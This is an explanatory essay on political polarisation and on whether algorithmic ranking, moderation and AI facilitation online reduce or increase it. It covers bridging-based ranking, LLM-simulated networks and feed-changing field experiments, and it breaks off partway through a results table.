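# Can AI-guided facilitation reduce polarisation in online debate, and what are the risks of letting algorithms moderate opinion?

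## Kinds of polarisation and the tools that act on online debate

Political polarisation is the division of a society into opposed political camps. Political scientists first studied it as disagreement over policy, and later also as dislike of citizens and politicians on the other side. Much of the argument between the camps now takes place on social media, which more than 5.5 billion people use, according to *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Van Bavel, 2026). Software chooses which posts each user sees and removes some posts. With large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, classify and converse, software can also take part in the discussion by rewording an angry message, putting a question to a group or drafting a compromise. Some researchers hope that such tools will make online debate less hostile, while others worry that the tools give whoever runs them a way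 to shape what people think. Both groups talk about "polarisation", a word that covers several things that do not always rise or fall together.

### Distance, dislike and misperception

Issue polarisation is how far apart people's positions on policy questions are. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, regardless of how much the two sides disagree on policy. Misperception is a mistaken picture of what the other side believes or does. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false polarization" for cases where people exaggerate the differences.

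Two hypothetical parties disagree about a fuel tax. On a scale from 0 (abolish it) to 10 (double it), supporters of party A average 8 and supporters of party B average 2. Ten years later the averages are 7 and 4, so issue polarisation, the distance between their views, has halved from 6 points to 3. Over the same decade, which included several ugly elections, affective polarisation rose, and the two groups now dislike each other far more. Party A's supporters also guess that party B's supporters average 1, when the true figure is 4. A newspaper that printed the true figure might correct the guess without changing anybody's view of the tax, and perhaps without making anybody like the other party more.

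Erdogan and colleagues describe a long dispute over American survey data. Some political scientists see voters moving apart on policy, while others see only sorting, in which voters choose the party that matches beliefs they already hold. Sorting can look like voters moving apart because it widens the gap between party averages without changing anyone's opinion. If five voters sit at 3 and five at 7, and each party has a mix of both, the party averages are close together. If the voters then regroup by opinion, the averages become 3 and 7. Erdogan and colleagues also report that hostility between partisans can grow even when the ideological distance between them does not.

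*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) models voters along a left-right line that a boundary divides into two groups, and defines affective polarisation as the average animosity across all voters. In this model, average animosity rises when opinion becomes more polarised around the boundary. Other shifts in opinion can also raise animosity, so a rise in hostility does not prove that people have moved apart in this way. The model covers only dislike that comes from the spread of opinions. Dislike with other roots, such as party identity, can move in the opposite direction, as in the fuel-tax example.

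Misperception deserves separate attention online because a feed is a poor sample of the public. Van Bavel compares social media to a funhouse mirror, in which a few extreme voices dominate and everyone else mistakes them for the wider public. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) measured the error in three studies with 1,090 Americans, reported in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Respondents thought that 43% of Reddit users post severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users share false news. The true shares are between 3% and 8.5%.

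### The feeling thermometer and effect sizes

Most studies measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a score of 50, the gap between the two ratings. These example ratings are close to real American ones. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*, Democrats rate Democrats at 75.9 and Republicans rate Democrats at 30.3.

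A gap of 50 can shrink to 48 because a person's rating of the other party rises from 25 to 27, or because their rating of their own party falls from 75 to 73. Few people would call the second change reconciliation, so it matters which one a study found.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs). The SD is the typical spread of answers in a sample, and the effect size is the change divided by the SD. If the gap has an SD of 25 and a treatment lowers it by 2 points, the effect is 2 / 25 = 0.08 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical treated person would be less polarised than about 53% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. That difference is too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

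The result depends on the SD as much as on the change. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) found an SD of 20.5 for animosity towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. With that SD, the same 2-point change is about 0.1 SD. Voelkel and colleagues estimate that American animosity rose by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016.

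### Disagreement, hostility and harm

Disagreement is not itself a harm. Voters have a choice only if parties differ, and a movement against an accepted injustice usually drives opinions apart before it wins anything. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, call disagreement and conflict "a basic feature of democracy". They locate the trouble in hostility towards the other camp, which in their account breeds intolerance, lowers social trust, makes people readier to endorse misinformation from their own side, obstructs compromise and can end in political violence. Voelkel and colleagues cite studies that tie partisan animosity to poor mental health, to discrimination at work and to the avoidance of family and romantic relationships. Hartman and colleagues, in *Interventions to Reduce Animosity*, add that it gets in the way of policy on pandemics, income inequality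 and education. Much of this evidence is correlational, so the causation could partly run the other way: miserable people may simply find more to dislike in their opponents. (Whether lowering hostility is a proper aim for a platform or a government is a further question.)

The most serious concern about hostility is that it weakens support for democratic norms, such as the other party's right to compete in elections. Druckman, Green and Iyengar write in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* that scholars "hotly" debate this claim. Some foresee dire consequences, some doubt the link, and others take a cautious middle position.

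The doubters' best evidence comes from Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*. They ran five survey experiments, four of them built on a trust game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to pass on, the amount passed on triples, and a second player decides how much to send back. Participants always played second, and the researchers set the moves of the first player, a supposed supporter of the other party. Over three rounds, the first player sent some participants a large share of the money and sent others nothing. In case the game was producing the results, the fifth survey instead corrected participants' misperceptions and asked them to reflect on a friendship across party lines.

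The trusting opponents made participants' feelings much warmer. Broockman and colleagues, who had 12,341 participants in all, equate the change with undoing three decades of rising hostility. Participants also became more comfortable with the idea of dealing with people from the other party. But their support for democratic norms and bipartisanship did not change, and neither did the way they judged their own member of Congress after seeing how that member had voted.

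Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments, such as videos, quizzes and writing tasks, on 32,059 Americans and got more mixed results. Partisan animosity fell in 23 of the treatments, but support for undemocratic practices fell in only six and support for partisan violence in five. This mostly supports those who doubt that reducing animosity also reduces antidemocratic attitudes. Yet the treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce support for politicians of one's own party who violate democratic principles. This correlation across treatments is weaker evidence than an experiment that isolates hostility, because a treatment could change both attitudes by separate routes.

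A link between hostility and democratic norms looks more likely outside the United States. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* (2026) describes an experiment in nine democracies, in which a third of the participants read that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and then named at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it warmed participants' feelings towards opponents by 3 to 10 points. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. The exercise had no effect in the United States, and Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may be too high for an experiment to lower. That can explain the American result in his study, but not the result of Broockman and colleagues, who greatly reduced hostility among Americans and still saw no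 change in norms.

These experiments don't rule out slow damage from decades of mutual contempt, because they measure answers shortly after a brief treatment, and Broockman and colleagues mostly managed to reduce hostility, not increase it. Still, the evidence that warmer feelings improve people's attitudes to dealing with opponents is much firmer than the evidence that those feelings protect democracy. A tool that narrows the thermometer gap should get credit for that, but claiming a benefit for democratic norms requires measuring support for those norms directly.

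### Ranking, moderation and facilitation

In a hypothetical thread of 200 replies about a plan to close a high street to cars, one reply calls cyclists parasites, and forty people have answered it. Another calls drivers murderers. Far down the thread, a shopkeeper explains which deliveries the closure would block and which hours might suit everyone.

Ranking determines which replies a user sees and in what order, without changing their wording. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time, and would probably put the parasites comment at the top because people keep replying to it. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of, so it would move the shopkeeper's comment up. The platform company normally controls ranking, but outsiders can sometimes change it. Stray and colleagues had volunteers install a browser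 extension that reordered their feeds, though it could not do so in their phone apps.

Moderation means removing, hiding, labelling or demoting posts under rules. Demotion is a border case, since a moderation rule triggers it and the ranking system carries it out. A moderator might delete the "murderers" comment as abuse and hide the "parasites" comment behind a warning. The shopkeeper's reply stays at the bottom. Platforms write the main rules and run automatic filters, and users flag posts. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) note that Reddit also relies on volunteer moderators, who often lead their communities.

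Facilitation means joining a discussion to help it along, without removing any comments. A facilitator might ask whoever wrote the parasites comment what happened on their street, invite the shopkeeper to say more, and sum up the two or three points people actually disagree on. Tsirmpas and colleagues find that trained staff do this work in some settings and volunteers appointed by the community do it in others, while ordinary users sometimes step in when they feel like it. They describe automated moderation as widespread on social media, but automated facilitation as still confined to academic research. Two related tools are the AI coach, which helps one person word a message or think through an argument, and the AI mediator, which collects the views of people who disagree and drafts statements they might all accept.

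The tools also differ in how easily users can notice them. Everyone in the thread can read a facilitator's question and object to it. A deleted comment may leave a trace, or its author may complain. But a user who sees one ordering of the replies cannot know what another would have looked like. Ranking is therefore the easiest of the three to use for steering, which means shaping what people think by controlling what they see.

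### How much interventions usually achieve

A result of 2 points, or of 0.08 SD, means little without a comparison. The most useful one is *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), which pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), from Westwood's university, Dartmouth, reports that 75% of the effect was lost after one week. For comparison, it also reports that partisan animosity rose by 7% between the American elections of 2016 and 2020.

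Holliday and colleagues then tried two ways to make the effect larger or longer-lasting. They gave 3,500 respondents several treatments in one sitting, and gave more than 5,000 respondents repeated treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither approach helped substantially. They conclude that such treatments cannot, on their own, reduce conflict across a whole society, and that lasting change probably has to come from the behaviour of political elites and the incentives that reward conflict. According to Dartmouth, they also regard genuine dialogue as the most effective single tool, but one that is hard to scale. AI facilitation is attractive because, if it works, it could support such dialogue cheaply at scale.

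Other estimates are no larger. The treatments that Voelkel and colleagues tested lowered animosity by 5.0 points on average, or about a quarter of an SD. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, pooled 41 experiments that brought members of different groups into contact and found an average effect of about a tenth of an SD. Lowe counted only the main outcomes of preregistered experiments, in which the researchers had publicly filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before the data came in. This guards against publishing only what worked, and may partly explain the low figure.

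The 5.4-point figure is an imperfect yardstick. It measures feelings towards the other party, so it does not translate directly into a change in the gap, and it comes mostly from one-off treatments. Stray and colleagues argue that changing a ranking algorithm is different because a platform can apply the change to every user at once and leave it running. By that argument, a smaller effect that lasts could be worth more than 5 points that vanish in a fortnight, but only measurements over months can show whether it lasts.

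How far to trust any such number depends on the kind of study behind it. A simulation can cover a whole network and show what follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show that real people behave as the model assumes. An experiment with random assignment can show that a tool caused a change, for the people and period it covers. Even a large field experiment usually alters the feeds of only a small share of users. As Stray and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore misses what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and politicians and journalists began to write for the new algorithm. Results from laboratory tests on mock platforms may not carry over to real ones. Observation of a system in use captures real behaviour at full scale, but the people who choose a tool may differ from those who avoid it, and that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. A case report establishes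 that something can happen, and often how, but not how common it is.

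## Theory and simulation: how ranking could divide people or bring them together

The argument that social media feeds divide people has four steps. First, hostile posts about the other side draw more replies, shares and clicks than calm ones. Second, a feed that orders posts by predicted engagement therefore shows people more hostility than they would otherwise see. Third, reading those posts makes people dislike the other side more. Fourth, writers notice which posts spread and write more like them. If every step holds, the harm compounds, because the ranking then selects from an increasingly hostile supply of posts. If reading hostile posts doesn't change how people feel about the other side, engagement-based ranking makes feeds more hostile without making people more polarised.

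Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this a "bias toward division" and argue that it extends beyond social media. Attention brings money and power, so newspapers that need readers and politicians who need votes face much the same incentive. Their evidence on politicians is anecdotal. People who write politicians' online messages report needing inflammatory language to compete.

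### What engagement-based ranking selects

Much of the early evidence showed that emotional and hostile posts are shared more. That leaves the algorithm's role unclear, because users choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will share angry posts under any ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the top ten posts in each person's normal feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in shuffled order.

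The engagement feed was more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological one, by 0.24 SD in each case. Its political posts expressed more anger, by 0.75 SD. After reading the engagement feed, participants felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

Time spent on a site is a poor guide to what users say they value, at least for politics. This weakens one defence of engagement-based ranking, that it gives people what they want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed across all posts (0.06 SD), but they preferred the chronological feed for political posts (0.18 SD).

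The audit is good evidence for the first two steps together. Ranking by predicted engagement showed people more hostility than their own choice of accounts would have. It is much weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, because participants reported their feelings straight after each post. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on affective polarisation over periods of up to three months. The audit also covers a single period, so it can't show whether users adapt their posts to the algorithm. If Twitter's users had already learned to write what it rewards, those posts would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate the harm. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

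Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the ten posts that person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A variant that broke ties in favour of posts without hostility reduced attacks without making the feed more one-sided. With only about twenty posts per person to choose from, the study is a rough guide to what a platform could do, but it suggests that a feed built on what people say they want to see can be both more pleasant and more one-sided.

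### Why like-minded groups move to extremes

Like-minded groups are at risk of group polarisation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Going to Extremes* (Sunstein, 2009). After discussion, members of a group usually hold a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. Hundreds of studies have found this effect.

Six residents who favour closing a high street to cars might average 7 on a scale of support from 0 to 10 before they discuss it, and 8.5 an hour later. One explanation is that each resident arrives with a couple of reasons for the closure and hardly any against, so by the end everyone has heard a dozen reasons for it and perhaps one against. Even someone who weighs those reasons fairly will move towards closure. The other explanation is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so a resident who thought of herself as a keen supporter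 may find that she is only average and increase her support to keep her standing. Groups whose members are conscious of a shared identity, such as belonging to a party, tend to move further, as do groups that meet repeatedly without hearing other views.

This shift is within one group, but it becomes issue polarisation when the opponents hold their own meeting. If they move from 3 to 1.5 while the supporters move from 7 to 8.5, the gap grows from 4 points to 7.

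The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is one-sided argument, a discussion needs members who disagree or a facilitator who presents the missing arguments. If the problem is social comparison, it would help to record people's views privately before they see anyone else's and to hide running totals of likes. However, Ovadya and Thorburn warn that simply showing people content from the other side can make conflict worse, so it matters which of the other side's posts they see.

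### How bridging-based ranking works

A reader can find an opponent's argument fair and still reject it, so the approval that bridging-based ranking rewards does not imply agreement.

The best-documented formula comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the system's original name), predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as follows:

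**predicted rating = constant + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

The constant reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient one rater is. The factors are positions on a scale of viewpoints. The computer infers them from similarities in how people rate notes, without anyone labelling raters as left or right. The product of the rater's and note's factors raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, which serves as the note's score, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

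The same formula can score ordinary posts. Suppose group L makes up 80% of users and group R 20%. Post A pleases 90% of L and 10% of R, while post B pleases 60% of each. Ranking by popularity puts A first:

- A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- B: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.60

If every L rater has a factor of +1, every R rater has a factor of −1, and the constant and rater intercepts are zero, then for post A, intercept + factor must equal 0.9 and intercept − factor must equal 0.1. Its intercept is therefore 0.5 and its factor is 0.4. For post B, both sums equal 0.6, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.6, which ranks it above A. The intercept is the midpoint between the two groups' approval rates, so L having four times as many raters does not raise A's intercept.

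This works neatly because both groups have voted. Suppose instead that only five L raters have seen a post, and all five approve. Intercept and factor must now add up to 1, which an intercept of 1 and a factor of 0 would satisfy as well as the reverse. Wojcik and colleagues settle the matter with penalties, a technique called regularisation. The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Since intercepts cost five times as much, the cheapest solution puts most of the approval into the factor: about 0.83, with an intercept of only 0.17. If five R raters then approve too, a large factor would predict the opposite of what they did. The factor falls to zero and the intercept rises to about 0.99. A post therefore cannot earn a high score from one camp alone, however enthusiastic. (Twitter's cut-off for publishing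 a note was 0.40, but the real system also estimates the terms set to zero here, so the scores are not directly comparable.)

Wojcik and colleagues compared the bridging formula with a plain supermajority rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In a survey experiment, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. In a later wave, the reduction for the formula's notes was 26%.

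If authors adapt to what a ranking rewards, bridging should lead them to write for both sides. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) hints at this. It found that notes and contributors were less ideologically divided after the formula was introduced, though other things may have changed at the same time.

### Where approval across groups misleads

A photograph of a puppy that 95% of both groups like scores 0.95 and ranks above every post about tax. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that their proposal could promote cat videos, which would raise approval across groups but leave political debate unchanged. The formula might also reward vague statements that each side can interpret its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this with data from Polis, a consultation tool in which participants vote on each other's statements.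 It scored each statement by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which would give post A 0.1 and post B 0.6. Vaguer statements did not score higher. Blandness may therefore come more from easy topics than from vague statements about hard ones, and a platform could limit it by comparing posts only with others on the same subject.

Truths that only one side accepts are a harder problem. Suppose a note correctly reports that a politician popular with group R lied, and 95% of L but only 15% of R find it helpful. Its intercept is 0.55, below that of post B. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that this follows from the design. They found that around the 2024 American election, 6.9% of election notes were published, against 14.7% of all notes. The opposite error is also possible, since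 a prejudice that both groups share would score well. Scoring a divisive truth too low does less harm in a ranked feed, where the post loses a few places, than in a system where the score decides whether a correction appears at all, because there the false claim goes uncorrected.

The formula also captures only the divisions that its factors represent, and Community Notes uses a single factor. If the 60% who like post B in each group trust public health agencies and the other 40% don't, B splits the public completely by trust in those agencies rather than by group. The model still gives B a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.6, just as it would if opinions within each group were random.

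Wojcik and colleagues kept to one factor because a second added little in their small pilot. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second factor cut the prediction error by a further 6% on ratings not used in the fitting, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, though they did not measure trust directly. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters between left and right, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second factor and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the factor to the model would not by itself get the most divisive of these notes published, because their intercepts stay low with or without it. Someone has to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides, which would make the rule stricter than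 it is now, or across either one, which would make it looser.

The formula also depends on honest raters. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to bias among raters.

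### Networks of simulated users

The formula shows how to score a post, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a whole network used a different ranking for months while people followed, reposted and reacted. Outside researchers cannot run that experiment on X, so some simulate a network with LLMs as the users.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated 500 users with personas drawn from an American election survey. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, determined what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed over 10,000 steps. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers.

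The network soon developed problems that people often complain about on social media. About 92% of links were between users of the same party, which gives an average of −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all links within groups) to +1 (all links between groups). A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was close to zero in one of the five runs.

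Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, one at a time.

| Change | Links between parties | Concentration of attention | Advantage of more partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Favouring posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Boosting posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
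| Boosting empathetic, reasoned posts | Slightly more | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hiding follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hiding biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

In the simulation, the chronological feed broke the cycle in which popular posts become more popular, but users who were more partisan gained a larger advantage. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. The result is in tension with the Twitter audit, which found the chronological feed less hostile, although the audit measured what people saw on one day and the simulation measured who gathered followers over time.

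Boosting empathetic and reasoned posts worked best, but about 87% of links were still within groups. Larooij and Törnberg call this a bridging algorithm, but it scored the wording of a post, whereas Community Notes scores approval by opposing camps. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, an earlier paper that Törnberg co-wrote, simulated a feed that highlighted posts liked by people with opposing views. Conversation across party lines was more constructive and less toxic on that feed than on two others. So ranking by approval from opposing camps has better prospects than the 2025 result alone would suggest, at least for the tone of debate.

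Larooij and Törnberg conclude from their results that the problem may lie more in the architecture of social media, where reactive reposting decides who becomes visible, than in ranking algorithms. Their evidence only partly supports this. The baseline already included algorithmic promotion, because half of every timeline consisted of widely reposted posts. When they replaced those with recent posts, inequality in follower counts fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality, so ranking had caused much of it. The conclusion holds up better for party segregation, which persisted after the change. They describe the effects as upper bounds because they applied each change in an extreme form. However, the ranking changes affected only the half of the timeline that came from strangers, and a real platform could reorder all of it.

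These simulated results may not carry over to people, because LLMs may not behave enough like them. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked one simulated result against a study of real users. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of real tweets and tested ways to raise engagement with reliable news. Adding news posts to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in the human study, with a similar gain per extra unit of exposure. This is encouraging for using simulations to screen ideas before an expensive trial.

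Their most striking result had no such check. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about seven times as much engagement as placing two at random. People miss posts low in a feed because they stop scrolling, but each simulated user received all forty posts at once. The effect may therefore come from how an LLM handles the order of a long prompt, and it could be much larger or smaller in people.

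Simulated users are least useful for testing whether exposure changes attitudes, which is the step of the argument that most needs evidence. Larooij and Törnberg measured links and reposts, but not dislike. They could have asked each simulated user for a feeling-thermometer rating, but the LLM would only have predicted what such a person might say, based on its training text. If researchers don't yet know what a month of hostile posts does to real readers, that text is unlikely to contain the answer.

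## Field experiments that changed people's social media feeds

Field experiments can test whether changing a feed changes how users feel about the other political side. Researchers randomly assign users to a changed feed or their usual one, then compare the two groups' survey answers. So far, switching off a platform's ranking algorithm has had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, but some experiments that changed which posts the algorithm ranks highly have reduced it by a point or two on the feeling thermometer.

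### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users of both platforms. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over three months.

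Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but made it show fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Polarisation again did not change. Other experiments in the project cut reshared posts or removed political adverts, and Stray and colleagues describe the null results across the series as robust.

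These results count against the claim that engagement-based ranking makes people dislike the other side. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later questioned the control group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), because Meta's emergency measures around the election changed its usual algorithm while the experiments were running. If those measures made the usual feed milder than normal, Guess and colleagues' comparison with the chronological feed understates the effect of the ordinary algorithm. Random assignment would not correct for this, since it only makes the two groups alike at the start.

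The objection is weaker against the study by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups used the altered algorithm. It also gives only a reason to doubt the null results, since nobody knows what the same experiment would have found in a quieter month.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments were also limited because they took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly a quarter had started on the chronological feed and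 the rest on the algorithmic one, and some in each group switched to the other feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on an index of questions about policy and current events. About 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Similarly, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. The index moved by 0.017 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this part of the study had three times as many people and so was better able to detect a change. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation.

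The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed switches the algorithm on. It shows her posts by a conservative activist who is new to her, and she likes them and follows him. If she later switches back, she still sees his posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone she follows. Someone who has used the algorithm for five years may have followed dozens of accounts this way, and will still be following them after switching it off.

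The data fit this account. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on. That figure comes from the few hundred participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, so it is much less certain than the survey results.

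The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. But people who turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

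If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, the Meta results show only that three months without the algorithm do not undo its earlier effects. The case against ranking algorithms could then still hold for policy opinions, but hardly for affective polarisation, because even switching on X's algorithm had no detectable effect on people's dislike of political opponents. The algorithm may still have increased issue polarisation. Nearly all of the conservative shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. That would widen the gap between the parties on policy without changing how much they dislike each other, although the sample was too small to test the difference between these groups reliably.

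The conservative direction may be particular to that time and place. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case happened to be conservative. In another country it could favour the left. (An owner could also tilt a ranking on purpose, but this experiment cannot tell the two apart.)

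### Moving hostile posts down, or up

Unlike the experiments above, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) singled out hostile posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They did not need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, sent it to an LLM for scoring and displayed it in a new order.

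The LLM checked each political post for eight things:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- a biased reading of politically charged facts

A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. A post that just called the other party's voters idiots would probably score one and keep its place in the feed. If it also said that no decent person would befriend them, that any compromise with them is treason and that their election wins should not stand, it would score four. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a tenth of the posts that participants saw were hostile by this measure.

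Two parallel experiments, with 1,256 participants in total, ran in the summer before the 2024 election. Each lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling, and this cut the treated group's exposure to them by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team was wary of removing anything because of possible "censorship concerns". The other experiment added about eleven hostile posts a day, all from the user's own political side, and raised exposure by 23%.

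After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues found no difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group more, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these emotional differences had disappeared by the final survey.

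This is the best evidence so far that what people read in a feed changes how they feel about their opponents, because feelings moved in the predicted direction both when hostile posts were reduced and when they were increased. The size of the effect is far less certain. For the reduction, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The 91% cut and the 23% rise also had about equally large effects, which is odd because the cut should have had a much larger effect if the response depended on the amount of hostile content. Attacks from one's own side, which made up all of the inserted posts, may cause most of the harm, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show a real difference.

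The researchers also included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so it is not known whether the 2-point effect would have lasted a month.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and tested three entries along with two algorithms of their own. The experiment included 9,386 Americans and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension applied one of the five rankings to each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except in the control group, which saw the platforms' usual order.

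Two of the five rankings only reordered posts and comments, using Google's Perspective, a set of classifiers that score the wording of a text. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities. The other did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. The remaining three brought in posts from elsewhere. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defy expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California. "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

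| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
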